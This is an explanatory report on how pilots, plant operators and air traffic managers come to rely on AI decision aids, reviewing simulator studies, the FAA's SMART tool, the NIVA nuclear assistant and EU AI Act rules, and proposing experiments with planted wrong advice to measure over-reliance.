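In interviews after the flights, 30 of the 32 pilots said the main benefit was having so much information in one place, which even the baseline table provided. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. One pilot in the combined group worried about thinking "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover". Another compared the system to a captain who names a favourite airport before asking the first officer, who will then probably agree.

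All the pilots accepted the coloured hints, although seven stressed that the hints had to make sense. The pilots mostly asked what the figures covered, such as whether the fuel on arrival included the final reserve, and asked much less about how the AI worked. These accounts are useful for design, but they do not show which version makes pilots safer.

Continuous support gives pilots more information to attend to in normal flight. Six pilots found the amount of information in the table overwhelming. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pilot spends three minutes per flight on the table and diverts once in 500 flights. She spends 25 hours on it for every diversion, when it might save her less than two minutes. That can still be worthwhile, because a minute may matter far more in an emergency than in a quiet cruise. Pilots also already keep a backup plan in mind, so a good table could replace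 some of that work.

The experiment did not measure workload, so it cannot show how large the extra burden is. Each scenario began only a couple of minutes before the incident, and the pilots knew one was coming. On ordinary flights, the table would rarely matter, and pilots might gradually stop looking at it. A pilot with the combined version would then be as unprepared for the recommendation as one who had never had continuous support.

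### The JARVIS tests and other recent studies

JARVIS, a European research project, is developing AI assistants for pilots, air traffic controllers and airport operators. The German Aerospace Centre (DLR) tested the cockpit assistant, AIR-DA, which Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed. Between 29 September and 30 October 2025, 21 commercial pilots flew each of three scenarios twice in a simulator, once with AIR-DA and once without it (DLR, 2025). The assistant helped with air traffic control instructions on the ground, situation awareness and decisions in cruise, and preparations for landing.

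The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their strategic decisions, workload and situation awareness, and asked how far they trusted the system. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, the European Commission's account, lists the same measures. Neither account mentions planted errors or a count of how often pilots followed wrong advice, so the researchers do not seem to have measured over-reliance. If AIR-DA happened to make a mistake, the eye-tracking data might still show whether the pilot had looked at the contradicting evidence. Comparing decisions with and without the assistant is harder if a pilot remembers the situation from the first attempt.

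Another DLR test made a comparison closer to that of Zhang and colleagues. For the European project DARWIN, DLR (2025) gave 19 commercial pilots a display that suggested solutions to problems and divided tasks between the pilot and the automation. One variant offered several solutions, and the other showed a single recommendation to accept or reject. The second variant also reassigned tasks without the pilot's approval, so any difference between the two could come from either the number of solutions or the task reassignment. In its initial results, DLR reports only that the display can support a pilot flying alone, and gives no figures on over-reliance.

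DLR has also tested an app that ranks airports for a diversion. In *DLR Project NICo*, González Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues (2025) had seven two-pilot crews use it after the flaps jammed on a simulated A320. The pilots liked the app and reported very low workload, averaging about 7 on a scale of 0 to 100. According to DLR's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025), 11 of the 14 pilots said it helped them decide faster. The study neither supports nor contradicts the finding on recommendations, because every crew had the app and the researchers report no deliberately wrong rankings.

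Hentati, Letouze and colleagues walked six airline pilots through three designs for a rerouting assistant (*Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*). When the assistant proposed a single route, the pilots decided quickly and may have accepted it only because it was good enough. They preferred the design that offered three routes. These findings are at most suggestive, because the study had six pilots and no statistical tests.

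No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison with pilots and included wrong advice. The closest test with experts is from emergency medicine. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 trauma-care providers worked through 12 simulated cases, with little time to decide whether an injured child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. The providers made more correct decisions with an AI summary and recommendation than with no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve decisions compared with no AI, but its results also did not differ significantly from those with the recommendation added.

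This result is evidence against removing recommendations altogether, and is compatible with the combined design for pilots. The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many providers had already formed a view and could use it as a check. In a real emergency, the information keeps changing, and Mastrianni and colleagues warn that it is hard to know when to show the recommendation. The team may start from a recommendation that appears too early instead of forming its own view, and may already have acted by the time a late one appears.

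## Operators in simulated plant control rooms

The pilots diverting from Hamburg could compare airports in a single table, but plant operators' evidence is spread over many displays, and they often have to open one to check a piece of advice. The control software can record when they do, so researchers can use a simulated control room to observe whether operators check advice as well as whether they follow it.

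### A formaldehyde plant with four kinds of support

Politecnico di Torino, Technological University Dublin and their partners ran experiments on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25. They worked in four groups of 23, each with a different combination of alarms, procedures and AI support.

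All participants dealt with the same three faults:

- The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, so they had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. The nitrogen keeps air out of the tank, where it could form a flammable mixture.
- The tank's main nitrogen supply failed. They had to switch to a backup that started slowly, and slow the methanol pump in the meantime.
- A cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. They had to keep the reactor safe for 18 minutes, by which time a field operator was assumed to have repaired the fault.

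The AI support was not an LLM. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, explain how it arrived at a recommendation:

1. A probabilistic model, built from expert knowledge and the plant's physical equations, estimates from the readings which fault is most likely. It can do this before an alarm sounds.
2. The system finds the procedure for that fault and shows only the steps that suit the plant's current state.
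3. If a step requires an exact setting, a second model calculates it. This model learned by trial and error on the simulated process, a method called reinforcement learning.
4. The system shows the exact setting only if it lies within the range that the first model recommends. Otherwise it shows the range.

The first model chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability:

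**expected utility of an action = sum over possible faults of (probability of the fault × value of the action if that fault is present)**

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model estimates an 80% chance that the nitrogen supply has failed and a 20% chance that the pressure controller has. Switching to the backup is worth 10 points if the supply has failed and 1 if the controller has, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2. Opening the valve by hand is worth 0 points if the supply has failed and 10 if the controller has, so its expected utility is 2, and the system recommends the backup. If a faulty sensor reversed the two probabilities, the system would wrongly recommend the valve, and its advice would look the same as when it was correct.

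The recommendation appeared in a box that blinked whenever the advice changed. Participants who agreed to follow it clicked to acknowledge it. The full procedures stayed on the same screen, so anyone who doubted the short version could check it against them.

### Faster recovery, with no clear gain in success

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analysed the records of 87 participants. The fairest test of the AI compares the last two groups, which had the same alarms and procedures. In the two tank faults, participants with the AI reacted sooner, recovered the pressure faster and had fewer alarms. They also scored better on overall performance, but that score is only a ranking of recovery times, so it repeats the finding on speed.

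The AI made no significant difference to how often people failed. An estimated 96% to 99% succeeded on the pressure-control fault without it, which left little room for improvement. When the nitrogen supply failed, an estimated 86% to 87% succeeded without the AI and 89% to 91% with it, and the consequences were significantly milder with it.

In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that people with the AI acknowledged more alarms. The researchers estimated success rates with two statistical models, which disagree on whether the AI helped:

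| Alarms | Procedures | AI | Success in alarm flood, Bayesian network | Success in alarm flood, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not prioritised | Paper | No | 22% | 31% |
| Prioritised | Paper | No | 52% | 38% |
| Prioritised | On screen | No | 36% | 43% |
| Prioritised | On screen | Yes | 31% | 45% |

With 21 people in each of the last two groups, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in success rates only if the true difference was at least about 40 percentage points. A substantial benefit or harm could therefore have gone undetected. Colouring the alarms by priority did significantly reduce errors in the flood (p = 0.034), but the researchers made nearly 100 comparisons between groups and report no correction for this, so the result could be due to chance.

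The AI may have helped less in the flood scenario partly because its recommended cooling system setting kept changing, sometimes abruptly. Participants had to follow it while dealing with the alarms. Abbas and colleagues found that participants strayed further from the recommended settings in this scenario and opened more procedures. An operator who cannot keep up with advice has not necessarily rejected it, so the distance between the operator's setting and the AI's is a poor measure of under-reliance here.

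### Less workload, and possibly less awareness

Abbas and colleagues compared 47 participants with and without the AI. These were probably mostly the same people as in the last two groups, so the results do not independently confirm the others. Those with the AI reported a lower workload and opened fewer displays on average. However, the larger analysis by Amazu and colleagues found no significant difference in displays opened for any of the three faults, though people with the AI opened fewer procedures during the pressure-control fault.

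The paper is inconsistent about situation awareness. The abstract and conclusion report that awareness rose with the AI, while the results and discussion report that it fell. The detailed results deserve more weight, and they show lower average scores on both awareness questionnaires. But the formula printed for one of them, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), differs from the usual one. Under the printed formula, a lower score would mean that the task made fewer demands relative to the person's spare attention, which would hardly be a loss of awareness. In the larger analysis, higher SART scores went with fewer failures, which suggests that lower scores do indicate less awareness, as they do under the usual formula. Even so, people gave these ratings after the scenario, and those who had just lost control of the simulated reactor may well have rated their own understanding lower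 as a result.

### Why these experiments cannot show over-reliance

The researchers treated the AI's recommendations as optimal, planted no errors in them, and counted any departure from them as the participant's mistake. The experiments could therefore detect under-reliance but not over-reliance. Both research teams reasonably warn that operators might rely on such a system too much, but their experiments could not measure how often that would happen.

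The drop in procedures opened is not enough to show over-reliance. Skipping the full procedure saves time and does no harm if the AI is always right, but could let a bad recommendation through if it is sometimes wrong, and the logs would look the same in both cases until the AI's first error.

A trust rating would not show how much an operator relied on the AI either. One participant who worked from the on-screen procedures instead of the AI's advice failed, then gave the AI a higher trust score than a participant who had followed it closely. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the first participant thought the AI would have led to a better result, so the score would reflect regret at not following the AI more than reliance on it.

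### Asking a chatbot or reading a dashboard

With an LLM, operators could ask for a reading instead of finding it on a display. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries, recruited online. Most were responsible for operations or production, but they were not control-room operators. Each used either a chatbot based on GPT-4o or a graphical dashboard, and both tools drew on the same invented factory data.

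The managers completed three tasks of increasing difficulty. The easiest was to find the day with the lowest consumption.

| Task | Accuracy with chatbot | Accuracy with dashboard | Time with chatbot | Time with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93.3% | 85.7% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Middle | 86.6% | 82.7% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hardest | 47.0% | 50.2% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

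Across all tasks, managers were 2.6 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were clearly faster with it only on the easiest task. They also rated their workload as lower with the chatbot, but this advantage more than halved between the easiest and hardest tasks on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. The paper's discussion section describes the workload advantage as having disappeared, although the estimates still favour the chatbot on the hardest task.

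Figliè and colleagues suggest that a dashboard keeps many figures in view, which makes them easier to compare and verify, while a chat user has to remember earlier answers or ask again. This explanation fits the results, but everyone did the tasks in the same order, so by the hardest task the dashboard group had also had time to learn where everything was.

After each task, the managers rated how likely they would be to act solely on the tool's information. The two groups did not differ significantly on this rating or in their willingness to act after asking a colleague. Managers with the chatbot were more willing to act once they had verified its information with another analytical tool (p = 0.009).

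These ratings are a weak substitute for a record of reliance. An operator can easily say they would verify an answer, but may not have time to do so during an alarm flood. The pilots who shut down an engine on a false fire warning also said that the warning alone was not enough to justify doing so. Like a trust questionnaire, the ratings cannot separate following right advice from following wrong advice. Figliè and colleagues themselves distinguish intended reliance from what people do.

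Their platform stored every conversation, which allows a better measure of over-reliance. Researchers could search the conversations for the chatbot's wrong answers and count how many the managers submitted. Average accuracy on the hardest task was only about half. The managers did not give their own answers before using the chatbot, but the dashboard group's results show roughly how people did on the same task without it.

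### What each control-room measure can reveal

Researchers have four main ways to follow what an operator experiences and does before she acts.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX ratings | How demanding the work felt | Whether it felt easier because of good support or skipped checks |
| Situation-awareness questions | Whether she knows a fact that contradicts the advice | How she learned it |
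| Eye tracking | Whether and when she looked at a reading | Whether she understood or believed it |
| Display logs | Whether she opened a display before acting | Whether she read it, and any reading already on the screen |

Operators use NASA-TLX to rate mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration, and researchers often average the six ratings. An LLM could lower the average by finding the right procedure quickly, but the average could also fall because operators stop checking the LLM's answers against the plant. A lower workload score is an improvement only if operators' decisions don't get worse when the advice is flawed.

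Researchers can measure operators' situation awareness in several ways. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), they freeze the simulation and ask factual questions, such as whether the tank pressure is rising. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), they ask questions while the task continues. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate their own understanding and the demands on their attention, so SART is more like a workload questionnaire than a test of knowledge.

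A factual question can show that an operator followed advice without knowing about the reading that contradicted it. But if the researcher asks about the nitrogen flow before the operator acts, the question may prompt her to check the flow meter. The researcher should therefore ask this question after her decision, even though she may have learned the answer after making it.

Eye tracking can record glances that the control software does not log. Abbas and colleagues used tracking glasses and found that participants with the AI concentrated more on its suggestions than on the full procedures. Individuals varied widely, with some looking almost only at the AI's advice and others comparing it with the procedure. A long look is hard to interpret because it may mean careful checking or confusion. Looking at the right evidence also does not guarantee a correct judgment, since the Rotterdam residents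 looked at decisive findings yet accepted the wrong diagnosis.

Display logs are cheaper and do not require operators to wear anything. In the formaldehyde experiment, people who opened more displays were less likely to fail, after the researchers accounted for the fault, the type of support, the number of alarms and other behaviour (p = 0.008). Looking around may help, or people whose plant was already in trouble may have had no time to do it. Amazu and colleagues point out that opening many procedures can be a sign of poor awareness, so a total count mixes purposeful checks with searching by operators who are lost. An investigator needs to know which display held the decisive evidence and whether the operator opened it.

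The equipment also limits what the logs contain. The researchers could count procedures only for groups that used them on screen, because using a paper booklet leaves no record in the logs. A plant that replaces paper with screens would also gain a way to measure checking.

### Licensed nuclear operators with eye-trackers

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, combined several of these measures in a realistic nuclear simulator. The 41 participants were 33 licensed operators and eight other people with extensive simulator training. In a scenario lasting about 25 minutes, teams of two or three dealt with a ruptured steam-generator tube, which lets water from the reactor circuit leak into the separate circuit that makes steam. Operators must work out what has happened from changing readings and alarms.

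The operators wore head-mounted eye-trackers and sensors that measured skin conductance, a sign of stress. The researchers synchronised the eye-tracking data with the simulator logs. They planned two pauses for SAGAT questions, one after the diagnosis and one after the corrective actions, and collected SART ratings at the end.

Synchronising the log with the eye-tracking data lets each fill gaps in the other. Suppose the log shows that an operator opened the steam-generator display 20 seconds before closing a valve. The eye-tracker can show whether she looked at the radiation reading on that display or only at the valve control. In a team, a colleague may have read the value aloud, so an investigator reconstructing the check would need to know what the team members said, as well as who spoke and for how long, which the researchers recorded.

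The study aimed to predict situation awareness with a statistical model, whose predictions differed from the SAGAT scores by about 2%. This is weak evidence for the model because the reported scores ranged only from 0.778 to 0.791, and guessing 0.77 every time would have come slightly closer on average. The experiment is more useful as evidence that researchers can collect these records from licensed operators during a demanding accident. It did not test AI advice, so it provides no evidence on over-reliance.

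### A test for a control-room LLM

None of these control-room experiments gave licensed operators advice from an LLM, whether correct or incorrect, although some nuclear plants now use AI assistants. The components needed to run such a test already exist.

The two nitrogen faults would make a good pair because both lower the tank pressure but need different responses. In a run with flawed advice, the main supply has failed, but the LLM wrongly attributes the fault to the pressure controller and advises the operator to open the valve by hand. The tank display, one click away, correctly shows that the valve is already open and no nitrogen is flowing. A trained operator who checks the display has enough information to reject the advice.

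Thirty licensed operators might each work through 24 faults, some quiet and some with an alarm flood. At 15 minutes per fault, this would take six hours of simulator time, spread over several sessions. Each operator would handle:

- four faults without the LLM
- 18 faults with right advice
- two faults with wrong advice, neither of them among the first ten

The researchers would rotate the conditions, so that each fault came with right advice for some operators, wrong advice for others and none for the rest. Otherwise, operators might make more errors with wrong advice only because those faults were harder. The LLM's answer should appear as soon as the fault begins. If operators had to ask for it, some would never see the planted error, as happened with the chat assistant at Telluride.

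The main count is how often the operator opens the contradicting display between the start of the fault and her first corrective action. Opening it afterwards to see whether the action worked does not count. For the 60 flawed runs, invented results might look like this:

| | Followed wrong advice | Rejected it and chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the contradicting display first | 6 | 24 |
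| Did not open it | 27 | 3 |

Operators followed the wrong advice in 33 runs, or 55%. If they diagnosed the same faults correctly 80% of the time without the LLM, they would have been right in about 48 of the 60 runs, so the flawed advice led to about 21 fewer correct decisions. Most of the errors came from operators who never opened the display, so a designer could put the valve position and nitrogen flow beside the LLM's answer. This would help little if most errors had come from operators who had opened the display. In that case, the plant would do better to study how operators interpret the readings or how persuasive the LLM's answer is.

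Operators who opened the display may already have been suspicious, so the table would not prove that opening it prevented errors. The researchers could test this by making the display open automatically in a random half of the flawed runs and using eye-trackers to check whether operators read it.

Sixty flawed runs would give a rough estimate of how often operators follow wrong advice, with a margin of about 13 percentage points either way, or more if operators who follow it once tend to do so again. The estimate of how often they check the advice would be much more precise, because the 540 runs with right advice count too. Operators who have not yet looked at the plant usually cannot tell whether the advice is right. If they open the relevant display in 90% of runs without the LLM and 50% with it, the tool has greatly reduced checking, even if no one has yet followed a wrong answer.

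Operators who notice the first error may check more carefully afterward, so the researchers should report results from the first run with wrong advice separately. The researchers could also vary how wrong the advice is, as the Ohio State nursing study did, because operators may catch a very implausible diagnosis but miss one that is wrong about a single valve.

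## AI tools in air traffic management and nuclear plants in 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI tools spread through two industries where researchers have barely tested over-reliance on AI advice. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended a traffic-planning tool to all its en route control centres, and the US nuclear industry offered an LLM assistant to its plants. Both tools advise people who keep the authority to decide, but they are less directly involved in operating equipment than a cockpit assistant is.

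### What SMART recommends and who decides

The FAA's Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) tool combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing, to predict where demand will exceed capacity. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA began limited use of SMART around Washington on 21 September. Staff can use the predictions to consider changes to schedules and routes hours or days ahead. Flying, an aviation magazine, reported before the launch that the tool would focus on en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above.

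A recommendation passes through several hands, as described by Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*:

1. FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's data and forward scheduling recommendations to the FAA's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia.
2. The recommendations then go to individual air traffic control facilities.
3. Local managers at each facility decide whether to implement them.
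4. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

A bad recommendation would therefore usually waste time and fuel, but it could affect safety if it sent too many flights through one sector and overloaded the controller there. This could happen, for example, if SMART used an outdated staffing figure and overestimated how much traffic a facility could handle.

Several reviewers give more protection than one only if they check independently. Suppose the specialists, the command centre and the local manager would each catch half of all bad recommendations. One bad recommendation in eight gets through if they check independently, but half get through if the second and third assume the first has checked. In Skitka's study, pairs of students did no better than individuals when both watched the same aid. The local manager is probably the best safeguard, because she may know things the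 data streams don't show, such as whether a controller has just gone home ill.

SMART could also make recommendations easier to check. According to the FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Selects Air Space Intelligence* (2026), controllers often have to use numerous screens and spreadsheets to find the information they need, and the new software brings it together. But if the manager checks a recommendation against the same data that produced it, she will miss an error caused by a wrong staffing figure.

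### SMART does not appear to be an LLM

The FAA describes SMART as software that continuously analyses schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace conditions to predict traffic flows and potential conflicts. It is part of a larger system that uses predictive modelling to route flights around severe weather. The FAA's launch statement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*, describes a platform that turns data streams into recommendations. These descriptions fit a forecasting and planning tool. They do not mention an LLM, although some part of the software could use one.

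OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) also describes Flyways, an older product from the same developer, Air Space Intelligence. Alaska Airlines uses it to anticipate conditions during a flight from data on traffic, wind and weather. Flyways suggests more efficient routes to dispatchers, who choose the route themselves.

Button reports in *Aerospace America* that Max Li, an aerospace engineer at the University of Michigan, is leading a separate project to develop an LLM for the FAA's traffic managers. Li got the idea when an officer complained that certain traffic plans were hard to draft, including those for weather delays at airports with complicated traffic patterns. His team is also working on an LLM tool to help train the managers.

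An investigator would define an error differently for a SMART forecast than for an LLM's draft plan. SMART might predict that 60 aircraft will enter a sector in an hour, and she could compare that forecast with the actual number. The draft plan might contain 20 statements, one of which misapplies a local rule, and she would need an expert to find the mistake.

### Early savings and an unfinished evaluation

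By 10 November, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights and saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each, according to FAA figures that Ryan reports. Over 50 days, it helped reroute between three and four flights a day and saved a total of 30 hours and about 14,400 gallons.

These figures do not show whether managers rely on SMART appropriately. They leave out how many recommendations managers rejected and how many of those would have helped. Even the accepted recommendations are hard to score. If SMART predicts congestion and managers reroute the flights, the congestion may not appear, either because the rerouting worked or because the forecast was wrong. The FAA could investigate by simulating the day's traffic without the rerouting.

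Claimed savings also need a clear baseline. Alaska Airlines told OPB that Flyways saves tens of thousands of flying hours and roughly a million gallons of fuel a year. That is less than 100 gallons per hour saved, compared with about 480 based on the SMART figures. The two tools may serve different aircraft, but a gap this large suggests that the airline and the FAA count savings differently.

Critics have questioned the $875 million programme's safety and priorities, and say it will not solve the bigger problems of air traffic control (Rose, 2026, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*). Representative Don Beyer of Virginia was sceptical about the Washington rollout, but a conversation with Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*).

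On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the SMART rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluations, training and oversight. They also asked for details of a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards SMART had to meet before going nationwide. On 10 November, the FAA announced that it was expanding SMART to all 22 en route centres. If the evaluation began at the launch, it had 40 days left. According to Ryan, the announcement did not address the questions about testing and training.

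Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised at the launch that SMART would cut delays and reduce stress on controllers. It may do both, but controllers may also check less when their workload is lower.

### What nuclear staff ask NIVA

The Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) uses LLMs. The Californian company Atomic Canyon developed it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI). It has been available since August 2026 to the commercial US plants that belong to these industry bodies.

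World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes two tools. The Knowledge Assistant uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer questions in ordinary language. An engineer might ask it which guidance covers testing emergency diesel generators. The Operating Experience Assistant searches records of past events and answers staff's questions about the results. An engineer could use it to find out whether other plants have had a pump fail soon after a seal replacement.

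Staff at several companies, including Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, tried the assistants for six months before the launch. Austin's (2026) presentation, *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, lists decision support among the pilot's aims and labels all the screenshots as unverified output. The label is sensible but, like Skitka's "Verify" prompt, doesn't indicate which answers need checking.

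NIVA relies on a family of search models called FERMI, which Atomic Canyon trained with Oak Ridge National Laboratory on more than 53 million pages of data from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US nuclear regulator. Trey Lauderdale, the company's chief executive, told Power Magazine that generally available models got confused by nuclear vocabulary and made things up. The company concluded that it did not necessarily need a new LLM and could instead build sentence-embedding models. These turn each passage into a list of numbers, or vector, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. Search systems of this kind commonly compare a question's vector q with a passage's vector d like this:

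**similarity = (q · d) ÷ (length of q × length of d)**

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists. A score near 1 means the question and the passage are close in meaning. The LLM then writes an answer from the highest-scoring passages.

A passage can have a high score and still not apply to the case. The procedures for two reactors at the same site may differ in one valve number, and an old revision may differ from the current one in a single limit, so their scores could be almost identical. A developer can reduce this risk by filtering the results by reactor and revision, if the records are labelled correctly.

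### Which errors a citation exposes

If an assistant cites the passages behind its answers, an engineer can read evidence that the LLM did not write. How much this helps depends on what went wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 answers in 1,000 are wrong and staff open every citation:

| What went wrong | Wrong answers | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer misstates the cited passage | 10 | 9 | 1 |
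| The passage is outdated or about other equipment | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| The search missed a document that changes the answer | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 20 | 12 | 8 |

Even if staff check every citation, eight wrong answers remain. If they open the citations for only one answer in four, they find about three errors and miss the other 17.

An error is hardest to notice when the assistant misses a relevant document, because nothing the answer cites looks wrong. The missed document is like the events that the automated aid failed to announce in Skitka's experiments. To find it, the engineer would have to search again in another way, which is the work the assistant is supposed to save her. A citation can also make her more confident in a wrong answer, as may have happened to the dermatology physicians.

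### How a document error could reach the control room

Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an October article in IEEE Spectrum, which reports that nearly all 94 US reactors have had the chance to use AI in their operations this year and that most have accepted. These figures include products other than NIVA. Nuclearn, for example, has more than 65 US partners and helps plants file paperwork and find out how staff solved earlier problems.

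IEEE Spectrum also says that humans supervise the LLMs from Nuclearn and NIVA, which are kept well away from plant operations. Lauderdale expects people to keep making operating decisions for a very long time because of regulation and risk, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Spectrum article.

Even if an LLM has no access to a plant's controls, wrong information from it can influence a person who opens a valve. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that NIVA draws on operating records and corrective procedures for equipment, and is meant partly to help people make more informed decisions. Atomic Canyon's related project at the Diablo Canyon plant in California covers maintenance records, engineering evaluations and plant procedures, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

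An invented case shows how an error could travel:

1. An engineer is deciding how often to inspect a backup cooling pump. She asks an LLM assistant about earlier failures of that model.
2. The search misses a report that uses the manufacturer's old name for the pump. The assistant accurately summarises the other reports, which describe no failures within 24 months of an inspection.
3. She opens the citations, finds that they support the answer and recommends an inspection every 24 months.
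4. A colleague approves the recommendation, and the plant changes its schedule.
5. Sixteen months after the last inspection, the main pump fails. The operator relies on the backup, which soon fails as well.

The operator did nothing wrong and may never have used the LLM. Only the engineer could have over-relied on it, and only if she could reasonably have found the missing report. To examine her decision, an investigator would need her question, the documents the search returned and the evaluation that followed. Recordings of the control room displays would not include this information.

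The NRC's quality assurance rules already require someone other than the original designer to verify the design of safety-related equipment. This protects against an LLM error if the verifier uses other sources, but a verifier who asks the same assistant may get the same incomplete answer and take it as confirmation.

AI errors could also reach operators through paperwork for regulators. A licence application may contain a calculation that later sets a temperature limit, which operators then treat as settled. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) criticises proposals from AI companies and the nuclear industry to use LLMs in this kind of work. The company's engineers and the regulator would still have to miss the error, but both could be tempted to check fluent text less closely. In Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*, Simay Akar, a senior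 member of the engineering association IEEE, lists over-reliance on poorly understood models and bad results from bad data among the risks.

NIVA may also be used closer to plant operations. Atomic Canyon is developing a troubleshooting assistant and aimed to start a pilot before the end of 2026. Someone troubleshooting a faulty pump has less time to look for a missing report than someone preparing an inspection schedule.

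Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory are planning a public benchmark for nuclear AI tools, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks*. The benchmark could measure how often a tool retrieves the wrong document, but not how often an engineer notices. Training simulators could help measure how often people notice, because an error planted in the AI's output there would do no harm. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that Nuclearn and GSE Solutions are adding AI to simulators for operator training and analysis.

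### Project Bluebird: judging an agent like a trainee

SMART and NIVA give advice, whereas Project Bluebird is developing AI agents that could do part of a controller's job by issuing instructions to aircraft. The project is a partnership between NATS, which provides air traffic control in Britain, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Under its 2026 framework, an agent does simulator exercises used to train human controllers, and expert instructors judge it by the standards they use for trainees.

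Having instructors mark the agent is a more realistic test than counting conflicts in a simplified computer model. Instructors can recognise a plan that keeps aircraft apart but leaves the next controller with traffic that is hard to manage. The marks also give airlines, regulators and controllers a familiar standard for judging the agent.

The test's marks rate the agent and do not show how well a controller would supervise it, even though people take part. An instructor assessing a trainee expects mistakes and watches for them, but a controller who has supervised a competent agent for six months has much less reason to expect one. A better agent would get higher marks and might also make its supervisor less watchful.

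Researchers could test this in the same simulator by having the agent occasionally give a wrong instruction. Suppose it puts two aircraft on a collision course at the same height, 35 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, or 15 miles a minute. The aircraft must stay at least five miles apart, so the supervisor has two minutes before they get too close. The researchers could record when she notices the conflict, when she steps in and how much separation remains. They would also need to test controllers handling the same traffic without the agent, to see whether its presence delayed the response.

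### What the rules require

Regulators and professional bodies increasingly recognise over-reliance, but that does not mean they require anyone to measure it. The European Union's AI Act addresses it most explicitly. Aviation and nuclear regulators mostly rely on broader human-factors rules and guidance. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the international pilots' federation IFALPA have also published a joint position, which has no legal force.

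| Rule or document | What it asks | Does it require a measurement of over-reliance? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Design that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias | No |
| European aviation guidance on AI | Attention to how people and AI work together | No, it is guidance |
| European and US cockpit certification rules | Equipment that lets trained crews work safely and manage errors | Not specifically |
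| FAA roadmap for AI safety | A gradual approach that treats AI as a tool | No, it is a plan |
| NRC human-factors review guidance | Simulator tests of control-room crews | Not specifically, but the tests could include it |
| ECA and IFALPA position | Calibrated trust and training that preserves pilots' skills | No |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must make it possible for the people overseeing these systems to understand their limits, interpret or disregard their output, stop them, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on AI output automatically or too much. The Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics set in advance. A provider could include the rate at which users follow planted errors, but the Act does not require this.

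Knowing about automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself, since the students in Skitka's study still followed many false instructions after hearing it explained. A company could explain the bias to all its operators and still not know whether that made them less prone to it.

Under the EU AI Act of 2024, the requirements for most high-risk uses were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers can find the date that applies to them in the amended Act.

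Even in Europe, Article 14 of the EU AI Act would not cover every tool like those described here. The Act's high-risk list includes safety components used in supplying electricity, but probably not a document assistant. For most aviation, the Act applies indirectly, by requiring the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

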